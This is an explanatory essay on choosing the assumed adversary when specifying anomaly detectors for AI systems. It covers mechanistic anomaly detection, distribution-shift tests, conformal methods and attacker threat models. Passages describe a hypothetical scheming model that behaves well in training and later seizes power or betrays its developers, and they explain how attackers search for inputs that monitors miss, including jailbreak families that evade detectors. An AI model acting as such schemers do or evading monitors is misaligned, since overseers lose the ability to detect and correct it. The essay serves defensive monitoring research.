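# Choosing the adversary when specifying an anomaly detector for AI systems

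## What does an anomaly detector do, and who might be trying to fool it?

An anomaly detector scores each case against a trusted baseline and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Banks use these detectors to spot stolen cards, factories use them to spot faulty parts, and network administrators use them to spot intruders. AI safety researchers want them to notice when an AI system has started to do something its developers never saw in testing. Detectors appeal to all these groups because they can be built from a supply of good cases, without a list of the bad ones.

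The builder has to decide which sources of anomalies the detector should handle. Anomalies may come from ordinary change in the world, an outside attacker, or the monitored AI model itself, and a detector that works well against one of these can be worthless against another. The specification records this decision as the assumed adversary, a statement of who or what produces the anomalies and with what knowledge, powers and goal. The specification may also state that there is no adversary.

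### The parts of a detector

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, gave the example of a widget factory. Nobody there can define a bad widget, but the average widget is good. So the staff measure several properties of their widgets and hold back any new one that is more than a few standard deviations from the mean on two or more measurements.

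The detector learns its baseline from the widgets already measured. These are the trusted set, the cases accepted as normal. The score is the number of measurements on which a new widget is far from the baseline, and the threshold is between one and two. For an AI system, a case might be a user's request, the model's answer, or the network's pattern of internal activity while it computes the answer.

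A detector has two error rates: the miss rate is the share of anomalies it fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases it flags. Moving the threshold to reduce one tends to increase the other. At one extreme, a detector that flags everything misses no anomalies but has a false-positive rate of 100%. Researchers often compare detectors using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn anomaly scores higher than a randomly drawn normal case, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

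An operator cannot tell from any of these figures what share of the alarms will be real, because that also depends on how rare anomalies are. Suppose a service handles one million cases a day, ten of them anomalous, and its detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%. It catches nine of the ten anomalies but also raises about 1,000 false alarms (0.1% of the other 999,990 cases), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Even with a miss rate of zero, only ten of about 1,010 alarms would be real. With the miss rate still at 10%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000 for half the alarms to be real. Yet the original detector would score well on AUROC, at about 0.90 or higher.

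Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for a small computer network. He assumed one million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct, and he expected that nobody would bother to look at them. The number of intrusions was his assumption and the staff's reaction his guess, but the arithmetic does not depend on either being exact. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, raise the same concern about machine learning. They call for detectors that catch most anomalies with few false alarms, so that operators do not tire of responding.

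### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

An anomaly detector that checks only an AI model's inputs and outputs can miss a change in how the model gets from one to the other, because both can still look ordinary. Paul Christiano gives an example in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows). A diamond sits in a vault, cameras watch it, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will see over the next hour. The owner wants to use the predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe, but the model predicts only the camera images. A plan that ends with a thief feeding the cameras a false picture can produce the same images as a plan that ends with the diamond still in the vault.

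Christiano proposes asking why the diamond appears on camera. In a trusted set of cases without tampering, the picture stays constant because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, that explanation fails even though the picture does not change. The picture now stays constant because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and made something to match. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, the explanation fails at a different point, because the cameras no longer record light from anything in the vault.

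Mechanistic anomaly detection generalises this by flagging cases in which a model produces its output for a different internal reason than on the trusted set. In ARC's more formal version, a function *f* gives a number for each input, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set, *f* varies around its mean, and some explanation accounts for the variation. For a new input, the detector measures how much of *f*'s deviation from that mean the same explanation accounts for.

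An input can therefore be strange without being a mechanistic anomaly. Xu's example is a model that has learned to add and is given two numbers larger than any in its training. If it adds them by the same procedure, there is no mechanistic anomaly. Filan asked about the reverse case, a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then seize power. Xu answered that any good explanation of its behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always returned true. On day 50 the check returns false, so the explanation no longer holds, even if the model's visible behaviour hasn't changed yet.

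This approach depends on what counts as an "explanation", and Christiano acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition. He also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. Experimenters use rougher substitutes. For example, they might record a network's internal activity on the trusted set, fit a statistical distribution to it, and flag new activity that is improbable under that distribution. It is an open question in each case whether improbable activity means that the network produced its output for a different reason.

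The detector also depends heavily on its trusted set. Xu suggested to Filan that if new cases come from the same distribution as a trusted set of a million, a detector can flag every mechanism absent from that set and still have a false-positive rate of around one in a million, because any more common mechanism would already have turned up. That is right for a single mechanism but optimistic for many. If normal behaviour came in a million equally common kinds, a random trusted set of a million cases would miss about 37% of them, so the detector would flag about 37% of harmless cases. Christiano describes a related problem. His detector has to treat any mechanism as suspect if it is as rare in the trusted set as tampering might be. If a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond in view, and tampering might account for one case in a billion, each harmless mechanism is as suspect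 as tampering. He considers this manageable, and worries more that a clever new defence of the diamond would set off the alarm.

### Three sources of anomalies

Hendrycks and colleagues treat unpredictable accidents, deliberate attacks and hidden functions inside a model as separate research problems. A similar division matters when specifying a detector, because the answers to three questions depend on the source of the anomalies.

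| Source | What does it know? | What can it choose? | What does it want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change in the world | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| An outside attacker | Anything from a few of the system's answers to full details of the detector | The inputs, and sometimes part of the model's training | A particular result, with no alarm |
| The monitored model | What it learned in training, perhaps including how developers monitor it | Its outputs, and possibly some of the internal activity that the detector reads | Perhaps nothing its developers would object to; if it is scheming, some goal of its own |

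The first row is benign distribution shift, a change in a system's inputs that nobody made to fool it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets unusual stop signs. A sign may be tilted, half hidden, lit up on an LED panel, or held upside down by a traffic officer. Any of these can cause a crash, but the next odd sign the car meets does not depend on how it failed to read the last one.

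An adaptive attacker knows of the detector and chooses inputs in response to it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that malicious users have an incentive to try new strategies, since familiar ones are easier to catch. A collection of past attacks is therefore a biased sample of future ones, and the better the detector does on that collection, the stronger the incentive to try something different. How far the attacker gets depends on their access to the system, shown in the first column of the table. Someone who can only send requests and read the answers has less to work with than someone who holds a copy of the whole system.

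For the third row, ARC offers a hypothetical model that predicts videos but cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it deliberately gives wrong answers that help bring about a robot rebellion. A scheming model like this one behaves well when it believes it is being trained or tested, so that it can pursue other goals later. Unlike the attacker, it produced the trusted set through its own earlier behaviour, when it was already planning the later betrayal.

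The rows can also combine. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building and carries a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on special inputs. The trigger, the input that sets it off, is a particular piece of jewellery. An outside attacker has shaped the model and also chooses when to walk up to the camera, but the model has no goals of its own. A specification that lists only "attackers" leaves open which of these powers the detector must withstand.

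### Two standards for the miss rate

Let *s(x)* be the score of a case *x* and *t* the threshold, so that the detector misses an anomaly whenever *s(x)* ≤ *t*. One standard is the expected miss rate over a distribution *Q* of anomalies:

> Average(Q) = Pr[ s(x) ≤ t ], with x ~ Q

The other is the largest miss rate over everything the adversary may choose. Write *A* for the set of strategies open to the adversary, and *P(a)* for the distribution of cases that strategy *a* produces:

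> Worst(A) = max over a in A of Pr[ s(x) ≤ t ], with x ~ P(a)

The probability in the second formula accounts for whatever the adversary does not control, such as sensor noise. If the adversary fully controls the input and the detector is deterministic, each strategy either succeeds or fails, so a single undetected anomaly in *A* makes the worst-case probability 1.

A detector's average miss rate can be far lower than its miss rate against an attacker. For example, suppose a detector scores 90% of the anomalies in a test above every normal case and the other 10% below every normal case. Its AUROC is 0.90, and if the threshold is set between the normal cases and the high-scoring anomalies, its average miss rate is 10%. But its miss rate is 100% against an attacker who finds one of the low-scoring anomalies and can repeat it.

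The two numbers also require different evidence. Average-case testing estimates a detector's error rate from a sample of cases, assuming that later cases resemble the sample. If testers draw 1,000 anomalies from *Q* and the detector misses 20, then 2% is a fair estimate of the first number. It doesn't estimate the second, because the testers may never have drawn the strategy that succeeds. Bounding the second number requires a worst-case guarantee, which is an argument that the detector's error stays below a bound for every case or strategy available to the assumed adversary. As a first approximation, a worst-case guarantee is appropriate when an adversary is searching for the detector's mistakes, and average-case testing is appropriate otherwise.

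How useful either number is depends on the choice of *Q* or *A*. Sampling from the wrong *Q* gives a precise answer about anomalies that will not occur, and a proof over too small an *A* can be correct but useless.

### The same checksum against noise and against a person

Computer networks use a detector far simpler than any in AI, and it shows how much this can matter. When one machine sends a message to another, it can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. CRC-32, a widely used checksum, is 32 bits long, so it has 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values. If noise scrambles the message at random, the result still matches the checksum about once in 4.3 billion times.

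That figure is an average over a particular *Q*, and real errors do not always follow it. Stone and Partridge, in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, examined two years of internet traffic, including links where a CRC should have caught all but one error in 4 billion. About 1 packet in 30,000 failed a second checksum (the one belonging to TCP, the protocol that manages internet connections). The link-level check had missed these errors, for which the researchers identified nearly 100 different patterns or likely causes. The errors got past the check without any attacker because the designers' *Q* had left out much of what goes wrong.

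Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), an early encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, used the checksum CRC-32 to stop people tampering with messages in transit. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) showed that this did not work, because a CRC is good at catching random errors but "not resilient against malicious attacks". Its calculation is public and involves no secret, so someone who alters a message can work out how the checksum must change to match, and WEP's encryption did not prevent this. The average miss rate against random corruption was 1 in 2^32, but the worst-case miss rate against deliberate alteration was 1.

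Lengthening the same kind of checksum from 32 bits to 64 would cut the chance of missing a random error to 1 in 2^64, but it would not change the chance of missing a deliberate modification. Borisov and colleagues instead recommended a message authentication code, a checksum that can't be calculated without a secret key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry, *message authentication code (MAC)*, describes it as a way to detect "both accidental and intentional modifications of data".

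This stronger detector also assumes a particular adversary, someone who does not have the key. In 2001 that assumption was shaky for many wireless networks. Borisov and colleagues reported that most installations used one key for everybody, and they knew of graduate students who had extracted their network's key just to run an unsupported operating system. Anyone with the shared key can produce a valid code for any message, so a message authentication code under that key would have protected against those students no better than the checksum did.

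## What must a detector catch when nobody is trying to fool it?

When nobody is trying to fool a detector, it has to catch changes in the world that make the monitored model less accurate. Ideally it ignores all other changes, because a deployed model's inputs change constantly and an operator doesn't have time to investigate every change.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a model predicts a patient's disease, *y*, from their symptoms, *x*. Let *p* be the distribution of patients in the trusted set and *q* the distribution of patients the model is used on now.

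Under covariate shift, some symptoms become more or less common, but each set of symptoms points to the same diseases as before, so *q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x)*. This might happen if the clinic started treating older people. Under label shift, some diseases become more or less common, but each disease causes the same symptoms as before, so *q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y)*. The start of the flu season might have this effect. Under concept shift, the relation between symptoms and disease changes, perhaps because a virus has mutated. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) describes this as a change that moves the true boundary between the classes.

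Even a simple label shift can cause many errors. Suppose 60% of flu patients and 6% of other patients have both a fever and a cough. If 5% of all patients have flu, someone with both symptoms has about a 34% chance of having it. If 30% of patients have flu, the chance is about 81%. A model trained on the first group would predict "no flu" for people with both symptoms, and in the second group it would be wrong for about four in five of them.

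Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also use medical diagnosis as an example. They point out that an epidemic can change both how common a disease is and what symptoms it causes, in which case neither formula holds. They think the operator should care less about the type of shift than about whether it is harmful. In one of their simulations, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but a good model still performs well because the two classes barely overlap.

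Kuppa and Le-Khac cite measurements in which image classifiers lost 3–15% of their accuracy on new test images for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, both standard collections of labelled photographs. Measuring these losses required labels for the new images, and operators often have only the inputs.

### Comparing recent inputs with the trusted set

Without labels, an operator can still run a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of this test on images. The best one overall works as follows:

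1. Take a classifier trained on trusted images, and run it on other trusted images and on the recent ones. With ten classes, each image produces ten numbers, which are the probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes.
2. For each of the ten numbers, find the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the two groups, *Z = sup |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test turns this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed.
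3. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the ten p-values is below *α*/10. For *α* = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.005. Dividing by ten (the Bonferroni correction) allows for the fact that ten tests have ten chances to go wrong.

If the images are independent draws and the distribution has not changed, a single run of this procedure raises a false alarm with probability at most *α*. The miss rate has no such bound, so Rabanser and colleagues measured it by experiment. They simulated shifts such as added noise, rotated images and missing digits, and one adversarial shift. On average, the test detected 47% of the shifts from 100 recent images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. It detected 54% of large shifts from 20 images, but needed 10,000 to do as well on small ones. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, and the researchers suggest that a detector for single outliers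 might work better in that case.

They also found a shift they had not created. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, comes divided into training and test images, supposedly at random, but the sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right than those in the test images. Comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the cutoff of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ (0.05 divided by 784, the number of pixels). The shift did not make the classifier less accurate. In another experiment, the statistical test correctly distinguished photographs of objects taken from different angles, and the classifier was again equally accurate on both groups.

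So even a correct alarm from this test can give the operator no reason to act. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish recent images from trusted ones. A person then labels the images that this classifier most confidently identifies as recent, and the operator checks the original model's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample.

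### Raising an alarm only when errors increase

The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single test. If an operator ran an independent 5% test every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days would be about 79%. The operator could divide the 5% among all future tests, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this makes the tests much less sensitive. Their method lets the operator check the result after every case, and it responds only to an increase in the model's errors.

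The operator first chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The risk is the expected loss, written *R_S* for the trusted distribution and *R_T* for the cases the model meets in use. The operator also chooses a tolerance *ε*, the largest increase in risk that is acceptable. From a labelled sample of trusted cases, the method calculates an upper bound *U*, which is at least *R_S* with probability 1 − *δ*/2. As labels for new cases arrive, it calculates a lower bound *L_t* after each case *t*. With probability 1 − *δ*/2, *L_t* never exceeds *R_T*, however long the monitoring continues. The rule is:

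> Raise an alarm at the first t for which L_t > U + ε

To prove this, suppose the shift is harmless, so that *R_T* ≤ *R_S* + *ε*. If both bounds are correct, then *L_t* ≤ *R_T* ≤ *R_S* + *ε* ≤ *U* + *ε*, and the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one incorrect bound, which has probability at most *δ* over the monitor's lifetime.

This protection makes the method conservative. In one of the simulations, a sample of 1,000 trusted cases put *U* about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If the measured rate is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds only when *L_t* passes 17.5%. An increase to 16% would exceed the tolerance but trigger the alarm only by chance.

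The guarantee requires a bounded loss, independent cases, and true labels for at least some of them. The labels can arrive late, and the distribution can keep drifting. But *R_T* is the average risk since monitoring began, so it can hide a recent change. If a model has a 10% error rate for 10,000 cases and a 30% error rate from then on, the average takes another 6,000 cases to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around this, which is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any one of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will happen eventually, though the average wait for one is at least 1/*δ* cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses the same problem with a different procedure, whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

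Human judgement can be a poor guide to which shifts are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean MNIST digits and monitored it on altered ones. Some were blurred, some had a zigzag line across them, and some were shifted within the frame. The change of position arguably looks the least serious to a person, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the network's accuracy.

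The need for labels is the main practical obstacle. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that in web security, where more than a million samples can arrive in a day, labelling even 0.01% of them would take analysts eight hours of continuous work. One response is to combine a few true labels with many predicted by a model, an approach statisticians call prediction-powered. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to risk monitoring. Like the earlier method, its monitor tracks average risk over time and limits the probability of an alarm when there has been no harmful shift.

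### Flagging single cases with conformal p-values

Risk monitoring can show that a model has become worse, but not which of today's cases is the strange one. For that, an operator can convert a detector's scores into conformal p-values, which require no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The operator sets aside *n* trusted cases that played no part in building the detector. For a new case *x* with score *s(x)*, the p-value is:

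> p(x) = (1 + number of set-aside cases scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 set-aside cases score at least as high as the new one, the new case's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. An operator who flags cases with p-values of *α* or less therefore has a false-positive rate of at most *α*. This bound holds on average over possible choices of the set-aside cases, so an unlucky choice can produce a higher rate.

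The method needs many trusted cases when anomalies are rare. With *n* trusted cases set aside, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the operator would need about 111,000 of them to reach the false-positive rate of 1 in 111,000 from the earlier example.

Operators can also control the share of alarms that are false. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that the p-values of different new cases all depend on the same set-aside cases. If those happen to have unusually low scores, every new case looks strange at once. Fisher's test, a common way to combine p-values, therefore cannot reliably show whether a batch contains any outliers, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it for a batch of *m* cases. The procedure finds the largest *k* for which at least *k* of the p-values are no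 greater than *αk/m*, and flags those cases. The expected share of alarms that are false is then at most *α*.

For example, in a batch of 1,000 cases with a target of 10%, if only one case stands out, its p-value must be 0.0001 or less. If ten stand out, p-values of 0.001 or less are enough for all ten. The cutoff adjusts to the number of apparent anomalies, which the operator doesn't need to know in advance.

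Both guarantees assume that normal cases still come from the distribution that produced the trusted set. If a hospital replaces its scanner and every image becomes slightly brighter, the detector may flag most healthy patients without contradicting either guarantee. The guarantees also don't limit how many anomalies the detector misses, since even random scores would produce valid p-values.

### Why a sample is good evidence here

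None of these methods bounds the miss rate for every possible shift, so the operator has to estimate it by testing. Testing is reasonable without an adversary, because the weather, the flu season and the hospital's choice of scanner do not depend on what the detector misses. Sample size still limits the estimate's precision.

The two-sample test relies heavily on the assumption that nobody is trying to fool it. It reduces each image to a few numbers, and many different images produce the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues note that it is "trivial to construct pathological cases" in which the images change but the numbers stay the same. They speculate that such shifts are extremely unlikely unless someone causes them on purpose, and they state that their method is not a defence against worst-case attacks. Kuppa and Le-Khac make the same distinction for security systems, where an attacker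 may cause the drift.

Even without an attacker, the world can react to the monitored system. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and set off a feedback loop that erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The trading systems were helping to create the conditions they then responded to. Historical prices would have been a poor sample of those conditions for testing a detector, and a daily check for distribution shift would have come too late.

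### What a trusted set leaves open

The harder problem is that future anomalies may not resemble any that the operator has tested. Ideally, a detector would learn from normal cases alone and recognise anything else, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no learning method can do this in general.

"Learnable" here means that, as the trusted set grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest that any detector in the chosen class could achieve. It must do so at a common rate for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration. If every possible pair is allowed, detection is not learnable for any class containing two detectors that disagree about what to flag.

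Normal and anomalous cases can overlap. Suppose a width of 10.3 mm occurs in 1% of good widgets and 50% of bad ones. If one widget in 1,000 is bad, most widgets of that width are good, and the factory makes fewer errors by accepting them. If half of all widgets are bad, it makes fewer errors by rejecting them. The factory can't learn how common bad widgets are from a trusted set of good ones.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable when three conditions hold: every input is flagged by at least one detector in the class, there is no limit to how many different inputs a detector can accept, and the class has a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is). In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*,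 extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so the problem isn't only the choice of threshold.

They also found that, when there is no overlap, a large enough standard neural network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but meeting it does not guarantee that a trusted set of practical size will be enough. There are about 10^1888 possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey.

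Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, responded that these results make detection look more hopeless than it is. They relaxed the definition so that the amount of data required could differ from one pair of distributions to another. This changed several of the answers:

| What the designer knows | Learnable if the data required can vary? | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs? |
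|---|---|---|
| Normal and anomalous cases do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance *τ* separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the normal region is convex (with two or more measurements) | No | No |
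| As in the row above, and the normal distribution is continuous | Yes | No |

If there is a gap, so that every anomaly lies more than *τ* from every trusted case, a detector that accepts only inputs within *τ* of some trusted case will never miss an anomaly. But it will raise false alarms until the trusted cases cover the normal region. If normal cases fill a range ten times as wide as *τ* on each of ten measurements, covering that region takes billions of trusted cases. The designer also has to know *τ*, which depends on anomalies that nobody has seen yet.

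### Detectors built on classifiers

Many practical detectors reuse a classifier that has learned only to distinguish the normal classes from one another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a mistake. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measurement shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

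For example, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance measure detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A two-sample test might do better, because a large batch of dogs would raise the share of images classified as cats. But the operator couldn't tell from that share alone whether the extra animals were dogs or cats.

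A detector that relies on the classifier's uncertainty can flag a normal ImageNet photograph because it contains several objects and the classifier is unsure which one to name, and it can miss an unfamiliar object that the classifier labels confidently but wrongly. Across 14 image models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, uncertainty-based detectors missed more than 60% of the anomalous ones on average. In a language test, the miss rates were above 90%. However, one of the two "anomalous" datasets in that test (SNLI) has the same kind of question as the training data, so a model might answer it correctly, and some of those misses could be harmless by Podkopaev and Ramdas's standard.

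Larger models improve anomaly detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues gave a linear classifier examples of both normal and anomalous features, an advantage a real detector would not have. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult benchmark stayed more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but they measured it only for linear classifiers.

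Even a perfect model of the normal data would not solve the problem. In one of their examples, normal cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact distribution of normal cases and flags improbable values gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that flags high values has an AUROC of about 0.92, but nobody could learn from the normal cases that the anomalies lie on that side.

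Garov and Chaudhuri, replying to Fang and colleagues earlier in 2025, were more positive about practical detectors, which they said work "reasonably well". They suggested that real data may have convenient properties and that the detectors may be facing "average-case" samples. Li and colleagues accept that some methods do well on benchmarks, so the two groups disagree less about past results than about how far to rely on them. A good benchmark score is useful evidence if the benchmark resembles the anomalies an operator will meet, even if the detector measures the wrong thing.

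Li and colleagues think that for mild changes, such as noisy images or data from a new hospital, it is often better to make the model handle the input correctly than to flag it. Improving detection can conflict with this goal. When they trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of unusual images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

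The most direct remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else", but how well this works depends heavily on the examples chosen for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

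## What changes when an outside attacker chooses the inputs?

A hospital's new scanner changes the images without regard to what the detector misses. An attacker can look for an input precisely because the detector misses it. Let *H* be the set of inputs that would achieve the attacker's goal, such as every file that would steal a password when opened. With *s(x)* as the detector's score and *t* as its threshold, the attacker's problem is:

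> Find an x in H with s(x) ≤ t

A solution exists exactly when the lowest score in *H* is at or below the threshold. The average score in *H* makes no difference.

The attacker still has to find such an input, but random attempts are sometimes enough. Suppose a detector misses 2% of harmful inputs and an attacker tries them at random. The chance that at least one gets through after *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is 64% after 50 attempts and 95% after 150. If the operator closes an account at the first alarm, each account gives the attacker only about a 2% chance, so the average miss rate still matters when attempts are hard to repeat. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer attempts.

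Testers who sample inputs at random are less likely to find a rare failure than an attacker who chooses them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

An average over different kinds of attack can also mislead, because an attacker is free to use only the kind that the detector misses most often. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from real users, a detector called MTK caught an average of 74.2% of the jailbreaks across 12 families on Meta's model Llama-3. But it caught only 0.2% of the jailbreaks in one of those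 families.

MTK's AUROC for the same family was 0.918. The two figures are compatible because the jailbreaks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top few percent, where the threshold was. On the older Llama-2, lowering the threshold slightly would have raised the detection rate for this family from 11.4% to 100%, while raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%.

Tehabsim and colleagues also added examples resembling the missed family to MTK's comparison data. On Llama-3, this raised the family's detection rate from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to between 72.7% and 76.2%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the targeted family's detection rate, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to below 14%. An operator who patches a detector against a known attack may therefore make a different attack easier.

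### What the attacker knows

Tehabsim and colleagues assumed an attacker who submits published jailbreaks and does not try to evade the detector. Failure against an attacker this weak is strong evidence against a detector, because any stronger attacker could submit the same jailbreaks. Success would have been much weaker evidence in its favour, and how much weaker depends on what a real attacker would know.

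| Level of knowledge | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | Possibly a full copy of the monitored model | Avoid the detector only by luck |
| Aware of the detector | Some idea of what such detectors flag | Avoid the most conspicuous inputs |
| Able to query it | The detector's verdicts, and perhaps its scores | Learn from failures, up to any limit on queries |
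| Fully informed | The design, parameters and threshold | Search directly for harmful inputs with low scores |

Researchers often use other names for these levels. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists four common categories, which are "no-box" for an attacker with no knowledge and no direct access, "black-box" and "grey-box" for intermediate cases, and "white-box" for one with complete access to the model and its defences. A single label can be ambiguous because an attacker can download an open model without knowing which detector a company runs alongside it.

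Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the cryptographer who published it in 1883. Designs leak, and an attacker may have helped build the detector, a worry in insider-threat detection. A defence that resists a fully informed attacker will also resist one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues call defending against an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum".

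The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues say that a secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and that nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. The key of a message authentication code can meet both conditions, and so can random numbers drawn anew for each input. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract it. By this standard, a detector's trusted set is a poor secret, because collecting a new one may take months and an attacker can learn a little about what the detector accepts from each verdict.

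### Writing the attacker down

Security researchers call a written description of the assumed adversary a threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could change the network's weights. The threat model also limits what counts as a refutation. If a designer claims that a defense withstands input changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be important, but it doesn't refute the claim.

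To the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, Kuppa and Le-Khac add two fields, the strategy and the characteristics of the attack. For their own drift detector, which retrains itself as new data arrive, they specify roughly the following:

- **Goal:** to make the detector accept drifted samples as normal, and to make the classifier it protects accept malicious samples as harmless.
- **Knowledge:** the distribution of the data, the features and how the system computes them, and the classifier's answers to queries. The attacker does not know the classifier's architecture, the retraining schedule or the defences.
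- **Capability:** to manipulate the training data.
- **Strategy:** to corrupt the data at several points in time.
- **Characteristics:** repeated attempts, as opposed to a single one.

An attacker who controls training data has more power than one who only chooses inputs, since that control might also be enough to plant a backdoor. In experiments, Kuppa and Le-Khac's detector remained stable when an attacker had produced 20% of the test samples in each class, while the accuracy of rival detectors fell steeply. But they assume that the attacker does not know the defences, which goes against Kerckhoffs's principle. Because they state this assumption, readers can see that the result offers little reassurance about an attacker who finds out how the detector works.

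A specification should also state whether the attacker can adapt. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks from models that predict how an environment will change, lists adaptivity as one of six dimensions of an adversary. It classes any test of a fixed alteration against a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and does not count such a test as evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying. For adaptive tests, it says researchers should state the version of the defence, the number of queries allowed and what the attacker can observe.

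### Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification

Image classifiers make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually slightly, to cause an error. It has been very difficult to build a classifier that gets all of these right, so many researchers have tried to detect them instead, assuming this is easier. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely linked.

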